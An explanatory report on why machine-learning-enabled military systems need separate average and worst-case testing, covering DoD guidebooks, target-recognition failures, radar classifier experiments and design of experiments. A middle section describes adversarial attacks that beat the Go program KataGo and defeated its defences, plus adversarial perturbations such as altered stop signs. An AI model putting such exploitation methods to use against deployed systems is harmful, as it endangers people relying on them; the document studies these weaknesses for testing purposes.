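# Average and Worst-Case Performance of Machine-Learning-Enabled Military Systems, and Why They Are Tested Differently

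## What is measured when a military system is tested, and what does machine learning change?

The average performance of a military system is how well it does across the mix of conditions it meets in use. Its worst-case performance is the largest error it makes anywhere in a stated set of conditions, however rare. With most equipment, testers who carefully measure average performance also learn a fair amount about the worst case, because performance changes gradually as conditions change. Machine learning (ML) weakens that inference. Developers who use ML run a process that extracts the software's procedure from a large number of examples, rather than writing the procedure themselves. An ML-enabled military system is one in which a model learned from data performs at least one function. Such a system can do well on average and still fail abruptly in conditions that lie between those of two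 successful tests.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) recommends that government test teams characterise average and worst-case performance separately. The department is building AI into more than 300 projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), which draws on a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. GAO surveyed one official on each of ten projects, whose tasks included identifying targets automatically and processing surveillance. Six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.

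### Developmental and operational testing

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) defines three kinds of testing. Contractors and the government carry out developmental testing to get feedback on a system's design and combat capabilities before initial production or deployment. The government alone carries out operational testing, before full-rate production, to establish whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing concerns survivability and lethality. In the US Air Force, developmental and operational testing traditionally did not overlap. An aircraft that failed developmental testing went back to the engineers, and one that failed operational testing went back to developmental testing. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), this sequence served most Air Force weapons well for 70 years but fails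 for AI, partly because developers must keep retraining a model as operating conditions change. The 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing, and the Department of Defense's *DOD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled systems.

### Test points and the performance envelope

Testers cannot try a system in every condition, so they choose factors, such as range, haze or background clutter, and a few settings for each. Each combination of settings is a test point. Five factors at four settings each make 1,024 test points, and a missile programme cannot fire 1,024 missiles. Testers therefore try some of the combinations and infer how the system would perform in the others.

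That inference depends on the system having a performance envelope, a range of conditions within which it should perform acceptably. An aircraft's envelope might consist of a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and the permitted weather. For a gun that fires at targets out of sight, it might be the minimum and maximum range, required precision and maximum rate of fire. Inside the envelope, behaviour generally changes smoothly and fairly slowly, so results at two neighbouring test points are good evidence of how the system will perform in the conditions between them.

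Engineers know where most of the exceptions are. The Department of Defense guidebook gives two examples. Near Mach 1, the speed of sound, the performance of aircraft and artillery shells can change rapidly, and engineers can predict this from physics. Two-way voice communication becomes sharply less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds, which is known from human-factors research. A team planning flight tests can therefore include extra test points near Mach 1.

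A team testing a learned model usually has no such map. In most cases involving ML, the department writes, no physical or empirical theory predicts where the counterparts of Mach 1 and 200 milliseconds will be. Failure regions, which are connected sets of conditions in which the system performs unacceptably, may turn up intermittently throughout the space of conditions, not only at its edges. This makes them hard to find and to report. A pilot can memorise an altitude limit, but would find it much harder to memorise a scatter of small pockets defined by haze, viewing angle and background clutter together. The department's companion volume, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), lists the same difficulty among its main challenges, noting that black-box components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios.

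Many learned models are also brittle, which means that a very small change in input produces a large change in output. Brittleness is easy to confuse with bad worst-case performance, partly because some technical communities use "robustness" to mean insensitivity to small changes and others use it to mean an acceptable worst case. A classifier that flips between two types of decoy is brittle, but this does no harm if the weapon would attack neither. A classifier that consistently misses every target in thick fog has terrible worst-case performance, even though it is not brittle. Brittleness also makes tests harder to repeat. Testers may be unable to recreate an input down to the last pixel, so two runs at what they recorded as the same test point can produce different results.

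### How developers train and score a model

In supervised learning, the most common way to build a classifier, developers start with examples labeled with the correct answer, such as an infrared image labeled "tank". The model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of them. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve an objective function, a numerical measure of how good the outputs are.

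A model with that many parameters could fit its training examples very closely and be useless on new ones. Developers therefore keep part of the data, typically 10 to 30 per cent, out of training altogether. They repeatedly divide the rest into one portion for training and another for validation, which means checking progress and tuning the learning process. When validation results stop improving, they fix the settings, usually train once more on all the data except the held-out part, and score the finished model on that held-out test data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training and test data the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

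The usual scores are averages. Accuracy is the fraction of test examples that the model gets right. Mean absolute error and mean squared error add up the sizes of the errors, or their squares, and divide by the number of examples. If L(x) is the error on example x, and there are N examples, the score has the form

(1/N) × [L(x₁) + L(x₂) + … + L(x_N)].

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard interpretation of this sum as an estimate of the expected error over the distribution the examples came from, provided they were drawn independently from it. The score therefore describes performance on the battlefield only as well as the test data represent the battlefield. Rare disasters also barely change the score. One fatal misidentification in 10,000 images lowers accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. In a more extreme example from the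 Department of Defense, a model that always predicts no terrorist attack would be useless despite being 99.99999 per cent accurate.

Developers can use a metric that measures the largest error instead of the average, but it covers only the examples they happened to hold out for testing.

### Three quantities

Some notation makes the differences exact. Let x be one condition, that is, a full combination of factor settings, and let L(x) be the size of the system's error there. Let X be a condition drawn at random from the operational profile, the probability distribution of conditions that planners expect the system to meet in use. Let c be the largest error that the mission can tolerate, and D a stated domain of conditions. Then:

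- average performance is E[L(X)], the mean error over the operational profile;
- the failure probability is P(L(X) > c), the chance that an error exceeds the tolerable limit;
- worst-case performance is the maximum of L(x) over all x in D.

The mean and the failure probability both depend on the profile, so they change if the system goes to a different theatre. The maximum doesn't depend on how often a condition occurs, only on the boundary someone has chosen for D. The failure probability also needs a value for c, and the department notes that ML developers generally cannot set acceptable error limits by themselves, because these depend on the mission.

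Two imaginary systems estimate a target's position. Their error depends only on the target's range, and every range from 0 to 10 km is equally likely. Any error above 10 metres is a failure. System A's error grows steadily from 1 metre at the shortest range to 3 metres at the longest. System B's error is 1 metre everywhere except between 3.4 and 3.5 km, where it is 101 metres. A target has a 1 per cent chance of being in that band, so System B's mean error is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101 = 2 metres, the same as System A's.

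| System | Mean error | Chance of an error over 10 m | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 m | 0 | 3 m |
| B | 2 m | 1% | 101 m |
| B, with a band of 10 m and an error of 1,001 m inside it | 2 m | 0.1% | 1,001 m |

The last row shows that the failure probability can fall while the worst case gets worse. Making the band a tenth as wide and the error inside it about ten times larger leaves the mean unchanged, cuts the failure probability tenfold and raises the maximum roughly tenfold, so a buyer who looked only at failure probability would call this an improvement.

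The mean error limits how often large errors can occur. For errors that are never negative, Markov's inequality gives P(L(X) > c) ≤ E[L(X)]/c, so here the probability of an error above 10 metres is at most 2/10, or 20 per cent. This is a weak guarantee, and the mean sets no limit on the maximum error, which can be as large as you like if the band is narrow enough. Testing at every whole kilometre would not help either, because System B would show an error of 1 metre at all eleven test points and look twice as good as System A.

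Other measures lie between the average and the worst case. Robey and colleagues define one that ignores a chosen small fraction of conditions and reports the smallest bound that holds for the rest. They apply it to small changes to each input and then average the results over inputs, so their version is narrower than a maximum over a whole domain, but the same idea can be applied to the toy example. Ignoring the worst 1 per cent of ranges gives System B a bound of 1 metre and System A a bound of nearly 3 metres. Whether it is sensible to favour System B on this basis depends on what happens at the ignored ranges.

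Searches for failures can be divided similarly. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure. None of these tasks is the same as finding the largest possible error. A search that finds a 40-metre error shows that the system can fail and that its worst-case error is at least 40 metres.

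In real models, improving worst-case performance can reduce average performance. Robey and colleagues review evidence that training a model against worst-case changes to its inputs degrades its ordinary performance. The guidebook describes the same trade-off for models that predict numbers, where developers can adjust the objective function to reduce the largest errors if they accept a worse average. A programme that specifies only average performance therefore gives its contractor some reason to neglect the worst case.

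### The guidebook's claim, and how firmly it is put

The Department of Defense guidebook argues (sections 2.2.1.1 and 2.2.1.2) that an average or typical figure often gives a poor picture of how an AI-enabled system performs overall. With many kinds of learned model, errors follow no predictable statistical distribution and do not worsen gradually at the edge of a well-defined operating envelope.

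If errors followed the normal distribution, or bell curve, a tester could measure their spread and calculate how rare the large ones are. System B's errors have a standard deviation of about 10 metres, so its 101-metre error is some ten standard deviations above the mean. Under a bell curve, an error that large would practically never happen, but System B makes it once in a hundred times.

The department concludes from this that ML-enabled systems "will typically require separate characterization of average and worst-case performance", and that the two will "potentially" need different test methods. For example, it "might be possible" to characterise average performance with traditional design of experiments (DOE), in which testers plan test points statistically so that they can estimate the effects of factors efficiently. Worst-case performance, however, "requires" sequential red-teaming,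 in which people or software choose each test case based on earlier results in order to find failures. If the system keeps learning in service, testers have to address both average and worst-case performance when they retest it after each change.

Section 2.2.1.2 explains that DOE relies on interpolation between test points. It assumes that the response is continuous and that the variation observed at the test points limits the interpolation error. Learned models do not always meet these assumptions, so DOE methods "tend to overestimate the predictability" of ML-enabled systems and fail to identify worst-case behaviours. The department says that standard statistical techniques "may not be sufficient", including covering arrays, which reduce the number of tests while still trying every combination of settings for any few factors, and response surface methods, which fit a smooth surface to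 the results.

Most of these claims are hedged. The firmest is that two quantities need to be reported, and even that is qualified with "typically". Using DOE for the average and red-teaming for the worst case is an example, not a rule. The exception is the unqualified "requires", which the next section softens by saying that search-based adversarial testing "may be useful" and that mathematical proof can in some cases bound a trained model's worst-case error. Neither passage cites test data. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on what DOE assumes and how learned models are known to behave, so it leaves open how often real military systems behave like System B.

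The department is blunter in the guidebook's summary of its second chapter, which states that comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components and that traditional test design is insufficient. The test office's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, says only that comprehensive testing is "very challenging" and that traditional design "may be insufficient". Jordan and Sparrow (2025), in *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*, a briefing on the guidebook from the Institute for Defense Analyses, kept the stronger statement about feasibility, but also listed whether anyone can adequately characterise an ML model's worst-case performance at all as a question certifiers would have to face.

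## What shows that a good average can hide serious failures?

The Department of Defense claims that ML-enabled systems need a separate worst-case figure, but evidence for this has to come from outside its guidebook. It consists of vivid accounts of military trials with few numbers, and controlled experiments with plenty of numbers, mostly on civilian vehicles and a board game.

The failures have three main causes. The training data may have left out conditions in which the model was later used. The model may be brittle, so that a tiny change causes an error even in familiar conditions. Or an opponent may have looked for a weakness to exploit. These causes can overlap, but a tester needs to know which are present because some are easier to test for than others. If the training data contained no fog, adding fog to the test set will expose the problem and lower the average. An opponent who studies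 the finished system and adapts to it is much harder to represent in a test set.

### Conditions missing from the training data

A model developed without images from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in that weather. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives this example and adds that conditions can also drift gradually from the training data, as landscapes change or dirt builds up on a sensor.

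Defense One's December 2021 article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a military example given by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. An experimental target recognition program first received data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from a different sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson put the program's accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent".

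The 90 per cent was the program's confidence in its answers, not a measured accuracy, although the headline makes this look like a fall from 90 per cent to 25. The article says only that the program did well in perfect conditions, so the case doesn't show a high average concealing a failure. It does suggest that an operator could not have relied on the confidence score as a warning. The evidence is one general's remarks, with no count of images. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change caused the failure.

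Simpson blamed the training data, and gaps of this kind are hard to fill. According to Defense One, developers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but military developers would struggle to photograph Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles from every angle. They increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images.

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme whose software picks out possible targets in satellite and other images. In a 2020 exercise, soldiers confirmed that the software had found a decommissioned tank before a message went to a rocket launcher, according to the opening of a Bloomberg report reproduced in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). According to Bloomberg figures relayed by the news platform Nordot, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven does so about 60 per cent of the time, falling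 to 30 per cent in snow.

These figures are second-hand and come without sample sizes, and 60 per cent is not a good average. They still show how little an average can reveal about one condition. If the 60 per cent covers all weather and a tenth of the images showed snow, accuracy without snow would be about 63 per cent, so the snow would have lowered the overall score by only about three points. Soldiers' accuracy in snow would be a useful comparison, since tanks may be harder to see there.

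More recent cases add less evidence. In a 2025 US Air Force exercise, AI software produced battle plans much faster than people did, but some of the plans would not have worked. An officer quoted in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* described the errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Without a failure rate or a cause, the exercise shows only that such mistakes can look plausible. In 2026 US forces probably struck a school in Iran, during a campaign in which they used AI to pick thousands of targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the error to ageing databases and a missed note, so the strike is weak evidence about how well any model recognises objects.

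The best evidence on accuracy measured condition by condition comes from synthetic aperture radar, which makes pictures of the ground from radar echoes. In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle. They varied the terrain, the radar's downward angle, the direction from which it imaged the vehicle, the radar band and the polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves). They then trained ten classifiers on some conditions and tested them on others. The table gives the accuracy of two of the strongest: SARATR-X, first trained on other radar images, and ConvNeXt, first trained on photographs. Random guessing would score 2.5 per cent.

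| What differed between training and test images | SARATR-X | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random division of all images) | 96.4% | 96.0% |
| Radar band | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Polarisation | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Downward angle, by 15° | 58.1% | 63.2% |
| Downward angle, by 30° | 41.2% | 45.1% |
| Downward angle, by 45° | 20.5% | 21.3% |
| Direction of view | 26.4% | 21.1% |
| Terrain (open ground to city, factory and woodland) | 19.5% | 16.5% |

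A buyer who saw only the top row would not know how much worse the result in the bottom row was. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the models in the top row also had far more training images, about 68,000 against 19,000 to 28,000 in the other rows. In a separate test, SARATR-X scored 85.2 per cent with about 18,000 training images from mixed conditions, even though it had ten more vehicle types to tell apart. Having fewer images could therefore explain most of the loss from a new band or polarisation, but far from all of the loss from new terrain.

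In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) removed this difficulty by training ConvNeXt on 230 images per vehicle type, whatever the angles. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 per cent at 30 degrees and 26 per cent at 45 degrees. Models trained at 15 and 60 degrees scored about 73 per cent at those two angles taken together, but only 57 to 58 per cent at 30 and 45 degrees. Someone who tested them only at 15 and 60 degrees, and assumed similar results in between, would have overestimated their accuracy there by some 15 points.

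Shaya also examined what the models used to tell vehicles apart. On MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles, ConvNeXt scored 99.1 per cent. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of background 16 pixels wide, and retrained the model. It still scored 73.3 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A near-perfect score on MSTAR therefore does not prove that a model recognises vehicles.

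On the newer vehicle images, the same kind of background clue stopped working when the terrain changed. Models trained on whole images scored 96.8 per cent on new images of the terrain they had trained on, but 22.8 per cent on new terrain. When Shaya blanked out everything outside the area around the vehicle, accuracy on new terrain rose to 30.8 per cent. The background had therefore reduced accuracy on new terrain, but it accounts for only a small part of the drop.

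Another of Shaya's experiments comes closest to showing a decent average hiding a serious failure. The models were trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the angle used for the test, but on images of ten other types only at an angle 30 degrees away. Accuracy was 81.1 per cent for the 30 types and 28.7 per cent for the ten. If every type appeared equally often, overall accuracy would be 68 per cent, which would not reveal that the models usually got ten of the types wrong. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the ten types fell to 9 per cent, and the models labelled almost nine in ten of those images as one of the other 30 types, so an analyst would have received a wrong identification rather than an "unknown".

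Learned models aren't the only systems whose performance depends on conditions. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) notes that automatic target recognition in the 1980s and 1990s was also sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. Such variation is a good reason to report accuracy by condition, but it doesn't by itself establish that ML needs a new kind of test.

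### Opponents who look for weaknesses

In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former Pentagon analyst Paul Scharre describes a system for detecting people, built for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research. According to Business Insider, the DARPA team spent six days training the system with a group of Marines. The team then put it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling as they approached, and another walked up behind branches from a fir tree. The Marines worked out how to beat the system in just a day, according to Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*.

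The story of Marines fooling a DARPA robot is thinly documented. HotHardware's *Marines Fooled A DARPA Robot With A Hilarious Metal Gear Solid Trick* notes that the anecdotes come from a source identified only as "Phil". There is also no detection rate for Marines who walked up normally, so the failures can't be compared with an average. The training data presumably included no somersaulting people, but the robot encountered them only because the Marines were trying to fool it. Some weapon makers seem to allow for opponents who try to avoid detection. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian manufacturer who recommends autonomous targeting for large offensives in which the targets are not camouflaged.

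Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces, provides much better evidence. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then available to the public, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo learns by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search that looks ahead, and it plays better with more search steps, or "visits", per move.

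The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network but had no access to its parameters. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A hand-written rule stopped this completely, so the researchers trained another adversary against the patched program.

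The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent.

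The adversary is weak at Go and loses to amateurs. Yet KataGo typically estimated its own chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, nobody had exploited the weakness. Those years of ordinary play amounted to a very large test of typical performance, but they had not revealed the problem.

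How far this carries over to weapons is debatable. The adversary needed a copy of KataGo to practise on and about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. An enemy may have neither a copy of a weapon's software nor enough computing. Without further training, the adversary won only 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned its strategy from game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, so exploiting a weakness may take no computing once someone has found it.

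### Did the defences hold?

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that a defended version, playing without search, won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against the original adversary. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same version, even with that version using 4,096 visits of search.

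*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences. The first was a later KataGo with more than twice as much of this special training. One new adversary, which did not use a ring, beat it in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. A new ring attack won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits, though *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, gives only 27 per cent at 65,536 visits.

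For the second defence, the researchers alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched with 512 visits, though only 4 per cent when it used 4,096. The final-round attacker did better against deep search, winning 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

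The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. At 65,536 visits, the new program lost 78 per cent of its games to an adversary trained against it.

So no defence held against an attacker who could train against the finished program. Each defence did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little effort compared with finding it. They suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is critical for testers because a system that withstands known attacks may still lose to new ones trained against it.

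Research on other games is somewhat more encouraging. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that methods such as training against a league of varied opponents generally made programs harder to exploit, although an opponent trained to exploit them still came to win more than half its games against every one. *GARIP* (2026) describes a change to self-play that made programs harder to exploit in those small board games where ordinary self-play cycles instead of improving. In *GPT-Red* (2026), language models' resistance to attacks on held-out tests also rose fairly steadily as they trained against adaptive attackers.

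### Brittleness inside familiar conditions

There is the least evidence for brittleness in the strict sense, meaning oversensitivity to tiny changes. None of the military cases is an example, because a new sensor, snow and a cardboard box are all large changes. Some of the confusion comes from differing definitions. In Defense One, the researcher and former Navy aviator Missy Cummings calls an algorithm brittle if it can't adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. That definition describes gaps in the training data and is broader than the Department of Defense's.

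Outside the military, the National Academies cite a well-known experiment in which researchers altered stop signs so that a classifier labelled them as speed-limit signs. They also warn that a little extra sensor noise, perhaps invisible to the human eye, can confuse an AI system. Wang and colleagues describe a test of the Go program KataGo in which Lan and others added two carefully chosen moves to a board. The moves barely changed KataGo's chance of winning, as judged by a deep search, yet they made it play badly when it searched with fewer than 50 visits per move. Wang's team considered the test unrealistic because the altered record implied that KataGo had just chosen a poor move.

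In both experiments, people chose the change because it would cause an error. The experiments show that harmful small changes exist, but not that a sensor would often encounter one by chance.

### Evidence on the other side

Some models do get worse gradually. In Shaya's experiments, average accuracy fell by about 18 points as the gap between training and test angles grew from 15 to 30 degrees, and by about 13 more at 45 degrees. The third result could have been roughly predicted from the first two. But the angles were 15 degrees apart, too far apart to reveal a narrow failure region between them. The averages also hide a lot of variation. At the same gap of 15 degrees, accuracy ranged from 37 to 73 per cent depending on which angles were involved.

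Newer models can also be more robust, but not under every condition. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, ConvNeXt beat VGG16, an older image classifier, by about ten points on a new radar band and by about eleven at a downward angle 15 degrees from the training angle. ConvNeXt did worse on new terrain, scoring 16.5 per cent to VGG16's 21.6.

The most important objection is that many of these failures reflect a test set with the wrong mix of conditions rather than a flaw in averaging. If half of the radar test images had come from new terrain, Shaya's model would have scored about 60 per cent instead of 97, and nobody would have called it accurate. The same probably applies to the Air Force program and its second sensor, where including images from a near-vertical angle in the test set would have lowered the score without any special search for the worst case.

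That remedy would not have worked for KataGo. Its users played it in the conditions it was built for, and a larger sample of their games would mostly have contained similar games. The ring attack became common only after someone trained a program to look for ways to beat KataGo.

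## How does design of experiments measure typical performance?

KataGo's users learned from years of ordinary play how often it wins, though not how it can lose. Military testers want to know a system's typical performance just as well, but they may have only a few hundred trials. They usually use design of experiments, which means changing several conditions at once according to a plan, then using statistics to estimate how much each condition affects performance.

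The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation for Test and Evaluation Guidebook* (2025) sets out seven steps. Testers define the objective, choose the response (what to measure), choose the factors and their levels (the settings to try), pick a design, run the trials, analyse the results and draw conclusions. The *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013), which contain training material from DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, give nearly the same list.

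Suppose a drone carries a camera and a learned model that detects vehicles. Its test team has chosen six factors: range, viewing angle, haze, darkness, background clutter and the share of the vehicle that is hidden. Each factor runs from 0, the lowest value planners expect, to 1, the highest.

### The response, the factors and their levels

DOT&E recommends continuous measures where possible, such as the time until detection or the distance by which a missile missed, because each trial then yields more information than a yes-or-no result. But requirements often specify a detection rate, so the drone's testers record whether it detected each vehicle. They shouldn't substitute the model's confidence score, even though it is continuous and easy to collect, because a model can be far more confident than it is accurate, as in the Air Force program that Major General Simpson described.

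To choose factors, a team lists everything that might affect the result and decides whether to vary each item, hold it constant or just record it. Under DOT&E's scheme, the choice depends on how much a factor matters and how often each of its levels occurs in operations. If a factor matters and its levels are about equally common, testers vary it fully. If one level dominates, they hold the factor at that level and only demonstrate performance at the others. This is a sensible way to allocate trials when estimating an average, but it produces the least data about rare conditions, including any in which the system performs badly.

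### Factorial designs

A full factorial design tries every combination of levels. With six factors at two levels each, that makes 2⁶ = 64 test points.

DOT&E's example of an air-to-ground missile shows why testers try combinations instead of changing one factor at a time. It has 16 shots, one for each combination of two missile versions, two ranges, two altitudes and two airspeeds. Averaging over version and altitude leaves four groups of four shots, with these mean miss distances (the example gives no unit):

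| | Lower airspeed | Higher airspeed |
|---|---|---|
| Short range | 11.3 | 9.1 |
| Long range | 9.9 | 40.8 |

Raising both range and speed more than triples the miss distance, but someone who started at short range and low speed and raised one factor at a time would have concluded that neither mattered. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. The new missile missed by 17.1 on average and the old one by 18.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

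A fractional factorial design saves trials by leaving out some combinations of factor levels. For the drone, testers can run half of the 64 combinations. They write −1 for a low level and +1 for a high one, list all 32 combinations of the first five factors, and set the sixth factor to the product of the other five. Each factor is then high at 16 test points and low at 16, and every combination of levels for any five factors appears exactly once.

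Running only half the combinations means testers can no longer separate some effects, which is called aliasing. In this half-fraction, they can't distinguish the effect of each single factor from an interaction among the other five, or each two-factor interaction from a four-factor one. Three-factor interactions are aliased with each other in pairs. *Test and Evaluation Framework for Multi-Agent Systems of Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lanus, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) explains that testers choose the fraction so that the effects they care about overlap only with high-order interactions, which they expect to be negligible. That expectation is less secure for a learned model, because its failures may depend on a combination of haze, viewing angle and clutter.

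### How many trials, and in what order

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. It depends on the number of trials and on the ratio of the effect to the random variation between trials. In a Department of Defense example, a new missile counts as an improvement only if its average miss distance is at least 5 metres shorter. Individual shots vary with a standard deviation of 10 metres, so the ratio is 0.5. DOT&E describes a 32-run test design for a naval computer network that would detect an effect with this ratio in a two-level factor only 54 per cent of the time. It would detect an effect as large as the random variation 93 per cent of the time.

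A Department of Defense guidebook uses a laser that deflects infrared missiles to show how design of experiments reduces the number of test runs. The design has four factors at two levels and one at three. About 34 runs give 80 per cent power to detect each factor's effect and each two-factor interaction, provided the effects are twice the random variation. Testing every combination once would take 48 runs (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3), not the 162 the guidebook gives, so the design reduces the total by about 14 runs rather than 128.

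Testers also have to deal with conditions they can't control. They replicate, repeating trials at the same test point to see how much results vary by chance. They randomise the order of trials, because a crew that fires all its short-range shots first will be more practised when it fires the long-range ones, and range will seem to matter less than it does. They also block, grouping trials that share a nuisance condition, such as the day or the individual drone, so that the analysis can remove its effect.

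The drone's testers fly ten trials at each of the 32 points, in random order, for a total of 320.

### Covering arrays and space-filling designs

Factorial designs are for estimating effects. If testers only want to know whether any pair of settings causes a failure, they need far fewer trials. A covering array of strength t is a set of trials in which every combination of values for any t factors appears at least once. For six two-level factors and t = 2, there are 60 such combinations, and these six trials cover them all:

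000000, 111111, 111000, 100110, 010101, 001011.

For any two positions, 00, 01, 10 and 11 all occur somewhere in the list. For a fixed t and number of levels, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors. This makes covering arrays popular for testing conventional software, in which interactions among a few components cause nearly all failures.

Lanus and colleagues point out that a covering array is certain to detect a failure caused by up to t settings, but may not reveal which settings caused it. Detection is certain only if those settings cause the failure every time. If a pair of settings makes the drone miss a vehicle in only 30 per cent of trials, and the pair occurs in one trial, the test has a 70 per cent chance of not detecting the failure. Covering arrays also need discrete levels, so testers must divide a continuous factor such as haze into bins.

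Space-filling designs spread points throughout the range of conditions instead of placing them at the corners. In a Latin hypercube with ten points, testers divide each factor's range into ten equal bands and place exactly one point in each band. Some arrangements that satisfy this rule leave large areas empty, so software usually also spreads the points as far apart as possible. Testers then fit a flexible surrogate model, often a Gaussian process, which predicts the result at an untested point from the results at nearby tested points and estimates how uncertain that prediction is.

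These designs suit computer simulations, which are cheap to run and don't need repeated runs if they are deterministic. The Department of Defense suggests starting with at least ten points per factor, which would mean at least 60 simulated flights for the drone's six factors. It recommends more if the response changes rapidly, though testers often don't know in advance whether it will.

| Design for six factors | Test points | Main use |
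|---|---|---|
| Full factorial, two levels | 64 | Estimating all effects and interactions |
| Half-fraction | 32 | Estimating effects of single factors and pairs |
| Covering array, t = 2 | 6 | Detecting failures that any two settings cause |
| Space-filling | About 60 or more | Fitting a curved surface, usually to simulations |

All four fix the test points before the first trial, unlike sequential red-teaming.

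### From trials to an average

Suppose that the drone detects the vehicle in 301 of its 320 trials, or 94 per cent. If p is the detection rate and n the number of independent trials, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

p ± 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n] = 0.94 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/320) = 0.94 ± 0.026.

The result is 94 per cent, give or take 2.6 percentage points.

Trials can easily fail to be independent. If the ten trials at a test point are ten video frames from one pass over the same vehicle, they may nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. When results at the same point have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The average from 320 trials is then only as precise as one from about 114 independent trials, and the margin widens to 4.4 points.

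Testers also want to know what affects performance. For yes-or-no results they usually fit a logistic regression, which relates the odds of detection to the factors and their interactions. The model uses all 320 trials to estimate each effect, so its estimates are much more precise than those from individual test points. Nine detections in ten trials at a single point would be compatible with a true rate from about 60 to 98 per cent. DOT&E reports that in one case, pooling the data in a model narrowed the intervals for individual conditions by 25 to 50 per cent.

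For example, half of the drone's trials took place in clear air and half in thick haze. If it detected 157 of 160 vehicles in clear air (98 per cent) and 144 of 160 in thick haze (90 per cent), then haze lowered the detection rate by an estimated 8 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 to 13. A test of this size could miss a smaller effect. If the true rates were 97 and 91 per cent, it would detect the difference only about 62 per cent of the time.

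### When missions are not spread evenly

The 94 per cent figure gives clear air and thick haze equal weight, but the drone may be going somewhere that is hazy on 80 per cent of missions. Testers can correct for this without more flights. They multiply the rate in each condition by that condition's share of missions and add the results:

0.2 × 98.1% + 0.8 × 90.0% = 91.6%.

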